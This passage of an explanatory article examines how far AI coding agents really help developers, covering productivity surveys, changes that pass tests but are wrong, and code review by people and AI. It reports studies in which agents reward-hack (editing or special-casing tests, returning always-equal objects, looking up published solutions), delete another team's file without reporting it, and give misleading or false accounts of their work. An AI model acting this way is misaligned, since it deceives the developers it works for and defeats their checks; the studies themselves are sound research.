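METR doubts that the true figures are so high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic. METR also examined the seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. Of the other five, two described abilities that seemed implausible for current agents, one seemed to have agents producing an impressive quantity of work, and two gave too little information to judge.

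The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The trial involved a different group and a different measure, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it is a reason to treat their current estimates with caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

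METR has also tried to estimate time savings without asking people. It studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. METR had an AI judge estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each successful result, then divided this by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The ratio for individuals ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

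METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on how much more productive the staff became. The transcripts leave out work that people did without Claude Code. They also include work that was hardly worth doing. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, tasks that the person would have skipped without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated manual time. The judge usually gave longer estimates than people did, and it tended to assume success if the user left without complaining. (That is a generous standard, given that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing pull requests in another METR study.)

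When METR asked several of these employees how much faster Claude Code had made them, all of their answers were lower than the judge's estimates. So people do not always overrate the help they get, though these employees may not be typical, because they work at the institute that discovered the problem.

The person with the largest estimated time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, and METR's first trial would have missed much of that benefit because it measured tasks individually. Parallel work may also make the saving harder for a developer to judge, since they are working on several tasks in the same hour.

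### More code, but how much more work?

Counting code avoids relying on memory but raises the question of what the code is worth. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asks what this implies about research, using a standard economic model:

U = M^β

where U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. The model assumes that AI does not help with anything else. If β is one half, eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

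The estimated gain is lower if AI uses more code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, pull requests contained somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed. Using a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4 times and the gain in research to about 2.1 times. Kwa also suggests that researchers may write code that is of little use, or write it for fun. Kwa's best guess is around 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The median estimate in Anthropic's survey of its own staff was 4 times.

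Access to a company's internal data does not necessarily resolve such disagreements. METR saw a great deal of confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the published version. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

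Some of the time one developer saves may become work for another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies that had adopted AI tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

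A developer whose agent finishes the password change in an hour may therefore be right about the time saved and still overrate the agent, if the review then takes an extra hour of a colleague's time that only the colleague notices.

### Confidence in insecure code

Developers can also misjudge the quality of what they produce with AI. In an experiment published by Perry and colleagues in 2023, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. As in METR's first trial, they thought AI was helping them when it was hindering them. The experiment used an early assistant, so it is not evidence that current agents write less secure code than people do.

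For the SOUPS 2026 paper *From Preventive to Reactive*, researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an agent, Gemini CLI. Most of the engineers had said they did not fully trust AI with sensitive code. Yet according to the paper's main account, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent. Elsewhere, the paper says that 12 of the 14 did not. Only two caught security problems that the task description had not pointed out.

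One task was to let users update their profiles. The agent wrote code that took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another user's profile by sending that user's ID. One engineer spotted this immediately. Another, working on a different task, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack the engineer had not considered. The other 12 either did not check security or said they were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would do well.

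The study had no group working without AI, so those 12 might have missed the same problems in code they wrote themselves. They also had little at stake. One engineer was happy with the result but said it would not be good enough at work. Even so, the interview had just reminded them all about security, which should have made them more careful than usual.

According to the same paper, the researchers who ran the MD5 hashing experiment also found that security prompts and guidelines made developers less likely to use insecure AI code. This suggests that many developers already know enough to find some of these faults but don't think to look. In the password example, the developer may be able to notice that the stolen phone is still logged in, but may not check and so count the task as an hour saved.

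## How can a change pass its tests and still be wrong?

A test suite checks only the cases that somebody thought to write down. Suppose the password change needs a small function to decide which sessions to end. The function receives a list of the customer's open sessions, in order of login, and the session in which the customer changed the password. It should return every session except that one. The agent writes this:

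```python
def sessions_to_end(sessions, current):
    return sessions[:-1]
```

The second line returns every item in the list except the last. It doesn't check which session is current, but the tests pass because each one happens to put the current session last.

| Open sessions | Password changed on | Should end | Function ends | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | laptop | none | none | Yes |
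| phone, laptop | laptop | phone | phone | Yes |
| phone, tablet, laptop | laptop | phone, tablet | phone, tablet | Yes |
| laptop, phone | laptop | phone | laptop | No |

In the last row, the owner logged in on the laptop first and then on the phone, which a thief now has. The function logs the owner out and leaves the thief logged in.

The developer sees that all three tests pass. The agent may have made an ordinary programming mistake by assuming that the most recent session is always the current one. Or it may have written code that recognizes the three lists in the tests and returns the expected answer for each. The tests would pass in either case, just as they would if the function were correct.

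### How much a pass is worth

What a pass tells the developer depends on how many wrong changes would also have passed. Let p be the share of the agent's changes that are right and f the share of its wrong changes that pass. If right changes always pass, then the chance that a passing change is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a change has a 70% chance of being correct before it is tested, and that correct changes always pass. If a fifth of wrong changes also pass, passing raises that chance to 92%, but if four fifths of them pass, it rises to only 74%.

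Passing the tests is also weaker evidence that a change is right when the agent can keep trying until it passes. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 70 of them right, and the tests catch 24 of the 30 wrong ones. If the agent stopped there, 70 of the 76 passing changes would be right, or 92%. Instead it keeps editing the 24 that failed until they pass, but it fixes only 12 of them and the other 12 are still wrong. Now all 100 changes pass and 82 are right. Retrying has produced 12 more correct changes, but a developer who merges whatever passes will merge 18 wrong changes instead of six.

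### Five kinds of shortcut

A shortcut solution is a change that satisfies the visible check without doing what was asked. Researchers usually call this reward hacking or cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". In the password task, it might take these forms:

| Kind of shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| Special-casing the tests | The code recognizes the lists in the tests and returns the expected answers |
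| Weakening the tests | The agent deletes the test that uses two devices, or rewrites it to accept any answer |
| Hiding an error | The database fails to end a session, and the code ignores the failure and shows a success message |
| Solving an easier problem | The code removes other devices from the list on the account page but leaves them logged in |
| Reporting work that was not done | The summary describes a trial on two devices that never took place |

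Whether an agent should edit a test depends on its instructions. An old test may require customers to stay logged in everywhere after a password change. If the agent was asked to change that behavior, it has to change the test too. A developer who sees an edited test therefore still has to find out why the agent edited it.

### Why training can reward shortcuts

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated check scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. For coding tasks, the check is often a test suite. A shortcut that passes the tests gets the same score as a real solution, so training makes both more likely.

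Training is most likely to teach a model shortcuts when the tasks are hard. Suppose a model solves an easy task honestly in 60% of attempts and finds a shortcut in 1%. Training rewards both, so only one in 61 rewarded attempts is a shortcut. On a hard task, the model might find an honest solution in 1% of attempts and a shortcut in 5%, so five in six rewarded attempts are shortcuts.

An agent's report can also be wrong and still score well. If a grader bases part of the score on the agent's summary without checking it against the work, a confident claim of success can score higher than an honest account of a failure.

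Companies can counter this by repairing the tests and penalizing the shortcuts they find. They publish little about how they train particular models, so outsiders can't say how much of any model's behaviour this explains. Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August showing that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

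### Tests that contradict the instructions

It is hard to count shortcuts, because a good one looks like a success. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this by making honest success impossible:

1. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has real issues from large projects.
2. An AI model altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version it changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version it added a test that contradicted an existing one.
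3. For SWE-bench, the researchers threw out any altered task that the original human fix, or no change at all, could still pass.
4. They told the agents to follow the written task, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed.
5. They counted every pass as a shortcut.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote code that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly, and others returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

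Small changes to the set-up made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification, GPT-5 passed the tests 92% of the time when the researchers asked it to follow the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them. That rate fell to 1% when they asked it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same instruction, OpenAI's o3 still had a rate of 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting it hand the task back to a person lowered the rate further to 9%, though this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

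Zhong and colleagues also tested letting agents submit several times. Averaged over all the models, this raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the rate of shortcuts on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

GPT-5's 76% rate applies to impossible tasks and can't be extended to ordinary ones, which it could usually pass by doing the work. The models are also more than a year old. But tests and instructions do contradict each other in real projects. If the password project still has its old test and the developer has told the agent not to touch the tests, the agent faces the same kind of impossible task. The best result would be a message explaining the conflict.

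More recent experiments found that an agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

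Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

Vaid did not test ordinary repositories, but an agent reads existing code before it writes more, so it may well add more shortcuts to a project that has already merged a few. A developer's instruction to "just make the tests pass" is also close to the one in Vaid's first round.

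### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The best current comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks that it could have done honestly, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

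| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers more than passing tests dishonestly. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

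The differences at the extremes are far too large to be due to chance, but those near the top may be. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, which suggests cheating does not have to increase as models become more capable.

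Gray Swan chose its scenarios to reveal cheating, whereas many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut, so these figures don't measure how often an agent will cheat in a developer's daily work. That rate is s × c, where s is the share of tasks that offer such a shortcut and c is how often the agent takes it. If s were 5%, an agent with Claude Fable 5.2's rate would cheat on about one task in 500, and one with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate on about one in 32. Nobody has measured s for ordinary software work, and it probably varies a great deal between projects. The tracker is therefore more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often the chosen one will cheat.

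How often agents cheat on cybersecurity tests depends heavily on the setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST searched its records of past agent evaluations and found cheating, confirmed by people, in 0.3% of those from one security benchmark. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and had every run audited. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Many had looked up published solutions online. Detailed warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

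Few developers give an agent a puzzle whose answer is already online, so those rates are little guide to how agents perform on their work. The gap between passing the tests and solving the problem is more relevant. Someone who saw only the passes would have estimated these models' success rate at more than 1.5 times its actual value.

Users also report shortcuts outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that people described in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, and many more as agents doing more than they should (1,566) or destroying something (622). Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so they can't show how often shortcuts happen. Shortcuts may also be underreported compared with other faults, because users soon notice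 a missing folder but can mistake a successful shortcut for finished work.

Efroni's benchmark is meant to count shortcuts in realistic tasks. Its coding and terminal tasks contain planted shortcuts, so that a program, rather than a person or an AI judge, can detect when an agent uses one.

### Changes that maintainers would not merge

A change can pass its tests without any shortcut and still be unfit to merge. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens with pull requests that pass SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for unfair tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, including 265 that had passed. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

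METR included the human patches because reviewers are inconsistent. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes. On average, the models' scores on the automated tests were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates.

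The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so it could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. If the maintainers would really accept only 55% of good human patches, every adjusted merge rate would go up by about a quarter.

The maintainers gave their main reason for rejecting each change. Some changes did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The software misbehaves only in the first two cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that did not fix the problem. More of the faults in Claude 4 Opus's changes concerned only code quality, and GPT-5 wrote notably worse code than Anthropic's models.

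Probably few of these rejections involved special-casing or weakening tests, because SWE-bench normally hides its tests from the agent. Zhong and colleagues had to expose them to study shortcuts. An agent can still solve an easier problem than the one it was given without seeing the tests, but METR's result mostly reflects ordinary mistakes and poor code. It is not a cheating rate and can't be added to the rates that are.

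The study put the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to the reviewers. METR says better prompting might fix many of the faults. But the study also favored the agents, because the maintainers ignored their usual requirement that a change include its own tests. The changes were also small, with the human patches averaging about 17 lines.

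All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure of one half should not be applied to current agents. But newer models have not closed the gap between passing and acceptable in every kind of work. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested on office work, much of which was not programming, met Epoch's standard for employees.

### When the agent also writes the tests

Many developers ask the agent to write the tests as well, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests. If the agent wrongly assumes that the current session always comes last, its tests will also put that session last and won't catch the error.

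*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) describes a project of this kind. Over several weeks, Claude wrote a 21,000-line program for recovering data formats from Apple software and a test suite about as long. No person wrote any of the code or tests. Leith examined 105 occasions when the agent wrote code and then tested it. On 15 of them (14.3%), the agent had introduced an error that the tests caught before the agent committed the code. Eight of the errors were in the new tests, four were in the program, and three were old tests that the agent had failed to update.

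So the tests an agent writes for itself catch some of its mistakes. The 14.3% excludes any mistakes the tests missed, and nobody could count those from a transcript of passing tests.

### What agents report about their own work

A developer who doesn't read the code often reads the agent's summary instead. To find out how reliable such messages are, Leith split Claude's 678 responses in the same project into separate claims and kept the 6,818 that appeared in prominent places, such as closing paragraphs and summary tables. Two AI models from rival companies then checked about 3,900 of these claims against the code, the session records and what happened later. The two models largely agreed with each other and with a person who checked 400 of their verdicts.

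| Kind of claim | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% |
| What caused a problem | 89.3% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% |

The last figure is unfair to the agent because it counts proposals that the user chose not to adopt. Without those, 93.4% of the proposed fixes held up.

These rates are for single claims, and a response usually contains several. If each claim has a 94% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a response with four claims has a 22% chance of containing at least one error. Leith found errors in 22 to 23% of responses, not counting proposed fixes. The true share may be higher if the unchecked claims also contained errors.

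Some of the errors would have been hard to guess from the way Claude wrote. When the user could not find a file, Claude explained that it was in a separate area that only the agent could reach, but the file had never existed because every attempt to create it had failed. Soon afterwards Claude ran the same command, got the same "file not found" error, and did not correct its explanation. All of this comes from one user's work on one unusual project, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

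A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method of training AI models that could match a human-designed one from a recent paper neither had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after accounting for how much it slowed training, and Fable's achieved no improvement.

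Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both agents explained their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

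These were hard research tasks, and the agents had failed at them. A developer's agent will more often have real success to report. But an honest report matters most when the work has gone badly, and Leith's averages may be too optimistic about those cases because they come from a project that mostly went well.

Asking the agent directly may not help much either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in its cybersecurity tests and found that all five models it examined had cheated without being prompted to. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, they said in less than half of cases that what they had done was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A developer can do better by asking the agent for claims that can be checked. The developer can compare a claim that all the tests passed with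 the output of the test run, and can check on a phone whether it is now logged out as claimed.

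## Do reviewers catch what agents get wrong?

The faulty `return sessions[:-1]` passed its three tests, so the reviewer is the next person who could catch it. A reviewer who knows the list is ordered by login and asks whether the current session always comes last could find the mistake in a minute. It is much easier to miss in a pull request that changes forty files.

### Complex code and AI labels

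*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers become more lenient when code is hard to follow or when they think an AI wrote it. The 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision (a specific edit offered in reply to a reviewer's comment), which they could accept or reject. The study varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was labeled as human or AI, and whether it was correct.

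Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically significant effect, and there was no good evidence that complexity mattered more under one label than the other. The paper's abstract reports that the effect of complexity was significant (p < .05) but not how large it was, so a team can't use it to estimate how many extra faults to expect in complex code.

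If people deferred to AI simply because it is AI, they should have accepted more wrong revisions under the AI label. The experiment found no support for this, but it can't rule out a modest bias. If the labels were split evenly, each group would have about 190 people. If around half of each group accepted the revision, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In an older experiment that Rahman and colleagues summarize, 37 students accepted slightly fewer pull requests when the label named a machine as the author, but the machine was a repair tool that predated today's language models.

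Even an impartial reviewer can have more trouble with an agent's work. The experiment changed only the label on the code, but an agent also changes the code that reviewers have to read. If it writes 600 lines where a colleague would have written 200, the review gets harder. Research hasn't settled how often this happens. The literature summary in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that AI-authored code is more verbose, but that studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's.

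### Starting from an AI's review

Many reviewers now open a pull request and find that an AI has already commented on it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a trial to see what this does to the person who reads next. Their 29 participants had all worked as professional developers and had 11.4 years of programming experience on average. The researchers planted 48 faults, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, in short Java and Python programs. Participants completed 72 reviews under three conditions:

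- They reviewed the program with no help.
- They started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4.
- They started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written it themselves but told participants that an AI had.

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. Many of those issues may have been real, so this doesn't prove over-reliance. The effect on their attention is more worrying. They mostly commented on the places the AI review pointed out, while unaided reviewers commented on widely varying parts of the code. They found more minor problems than the unaided reviewers did, but did not find more of the serious ones.

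The reviewers didn't save any time either, even with the review that named every planted fault, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They also didn't feel more confident in the result. They checked the AI's comments but looked less at everything else.

This could weaken a team that relies on two reviewers. Suppose each has a 50% chance of noticing the fault in the session function. If they look independently, at least one will notice it 75% of the time. Now suppose both start from an AI review that missed the fault, and that this cuts each one's chance to 20%. The pair will then notice it only 36% of the time. (These figures are invented, as the trial did not test pairs.)

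AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4, so people lose less by focusing on the code they flag. But people most need to find the faults that AI reviewers miss, and nobody has repeated the trial with a current model to see whether people still check the code it doesn't flag.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-authored pull requests. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, most reported lower initial trust in these pull requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving one than they would for a human-authored pull request.

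| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if some doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would count their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also gave test coverage less weight when the author was an AI. This is sensible for code like the session function, where the tests miss a fault that a reviewer will find by working through the case of an older laptop session.

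These answers don't necessarily contradict the experiment in which the AI label made no clear difference, because the two studies measured different things. Singh and colleagues changed one word beside an edit, while a survey respondent who imagines an AI-authored pull request probably also imagines a submitter who may not understand the code or be around to maintain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, supports this reading. Respondents cared about whether a change was limited in scope, whether anyone had validated it beyond the automated checks, and whether a person would answer for it after the merge. They did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject it.

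The survey may still exaggerate the difference. Everyone answered matching questions about the two kinds of pull request, which encourages people to contrast them, and few professionals would admit to approving code they had doubts about. In any case, more than half did not say they would block an AI-authored change if they still had doubts.

### What project records show

Reviewing looks much less strict in GitHub's records. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and found that 61.4% of the pull requests had no recorded review. They then compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects.

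| Pull requests | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by agents (33,596) | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, in projects with both kinds (9,616) | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, in the same projects (5,574) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing agents' and humans' pull requests about equally often, although the overall 61.4% figure on its own suggests that people accept agents' work without checking it. That figure is high because of the other projects in the sample, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Those projects may review everything lightly, or the person directing the agent may also merge its work.

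About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Excluding these instructions and the automated commands, pull requests with a human reviewer averaged 1.4 comments when an agent wrote them and 2.4 when a person did. These counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "looks good to me".

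Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. They found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing an agent's code than when reviewing a person's. This may be compatible with the result from Duma and colleagues, who counted comments across a whole pull request. Zhong and colleagues counted rounds within each conversation about a block of code, so their average leaves out blocks that nobody commented on. Reviewers could easily start fewer conversations about an agent's code but go through more rounds in each.

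The extra rounds may not mean extra scrutiny, either. If a reviewer has to tell an agent three times to handle an error properly, the conversation gets longer without anyone examining the code more closely. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. All of the projects also made heavy use of AI reviewers, so they may not be typical.

Studies of the same data can reach opposite results depending on which agents and projects the researchers include and where they set their thresholds. Duma and colleagues, like many others, used AIDev, a large public dataset of agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* notes that studies based on AIDev disagree about whether agents' changes are larger, how much effort their review takes and how often projects accept them.

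The survey and the records can therefore both be accurate. A developer may demand more evidence when reviewing AI-authored pull requests, yet leave most of them unreviewed. The survey covered the standards people apply during a review, while the main gap in the records is that pull requests often have no recorded review.

### Why a silent merge proves little

A pull request merged without a comment or a change may still have been reviewed carefully. A maintainer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, but GitHub's records don't show what anyone read, so Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed. The developer who gave the agent its task may also have read the code and tried it on two devices before opening the pull request.

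Even a perfect reviewer will leave most of a good agent's work unchanged. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its pull requests right, and a project has equal numbers of perfect reviewers and reviewers who read nothing. The perfect reviewers merge 80% of the pull requests unchanged, and the others merge all of them unchanged. If a pull request is merged unchanged, the chance that its reviewer read nothing rises only from 50% to 56%.

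Ten unchanged merges in a row by the same reviewer would raise the chance of carelessness to 90%. But that inference depends on knowing how reliable the agent is. If the agent is right 98% of the time, the same ten merges would raise it only to 55%. A manager who underestimates the agent's reliability will suspect good reviewers of not doing their job.

There is some evidence against the charitable explanation that maintainers were silently picking out the good changes. If they were, we might expect the code in those changes to be better. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that studies of agents' pull requests merged without comments have not found that code quality explains the merges. But code quality in this sense is not the same as correctness, and the maintainers may have been going by something else, such as who submitted the change.

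People can find objections when they look. In METR's study, maintainers would have turned down about half of the agents' test-passing pull requests. But the study didn't measure how many faults the maintainers missed. Researchers can measure that only if they know beforehand where the faults are, and they have run such tests much more thoroughly on AI reviewers than on people reviewing agents' work.

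### Can a second AI do the checking?

Some teams already leave much of the reviewing to AI. In the projects that Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied, AI reviewers started 56% of the review conversations. Few of these were about code written by agents, but in 872 of the 928 that were, the reviewer was the same agent that had written the code. An agent that wrote a function assuming the current session always comes last might well make the same assumption when reviewing it.

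Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how well AI reviewers find real bugs. (A "lights-off" factory is one where AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision.) Their public benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and works like this:

1. The researchers collected bugs that human reviewers had caught before a merge, and an equal number that people had found and fixed only afterwards.
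2. They traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it.
3. They gave an AI reviewer that pull request and a copy of the project as it stood at the time, without mentioning that there was a bug. The reviewer wrote a list of comments, with the most serious first.
4. Three AI models voted on whether any of the top five comments identified the known bug.

| AI reviewer | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | Average |
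|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed, which is impressive, and each review cost about $3. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 took about five months.

Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and humans and the AI together catch 82.1%. The researchers chose the bugs so that half were ones people had caught in review, so the 50% doesn't measure human skill. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the AI caught. Adding them assumes that people working alongside an AI would still find everything they found without one, and the trial by Tufano and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that.

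The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so we don't know how many of the roughly six comments Opus 5 made per review were worth a developer's time. The tasks also date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of the bugs. Bugs written by agents may be easier or harder for AI reviewers to spot.

AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. On another 800 tasks from two very large company repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The six frontier models in the study opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Across all ten models tested, most steps were reading or searching, and only about 8% ran code.

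The AI reviewers sometimes relied on the author's description of the code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition did not behave as described in a code comment and the pull request description, but every model approved it. A human reviewer who relies on an agent's summary makes the same mistake, so adding an AI reviewer may not help much when the summary is wrong.

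### Plausible patches that are wrong

A reviewer guarding the main code must decide whether to accept a change, which is harder than listing five suspicions. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this with 90 agent-written patches for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but using stricter tests and their own checks, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

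Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. They could read the project, write their own tests and run them, but they could not see the official fix.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% |
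| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% |

At low effort, Opus 5.5 returned 18 of its 90 verdicts without any recorded reasoning. All 18 were approvals, and six of the approved patches were wrong. A team that runs an AI reviewer at low effort may sometimes get approvals with little review behind them.

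The value of such a reviewer depends on how many wrong patches reach it. The stricter tests reject about 17% of agents' passing Django patches, so out of 100 patches, 83 would be right and 17 wrong. Opus 5.5 at high effort would accept about 79 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, raising the share of merged patches that are right from 83% to 91%. It would also reject about 14 patches, roughly five of them by mistake. If a developer took the AI's approval as proof, about one in eleven of the approved patches they merged would still be wrong.

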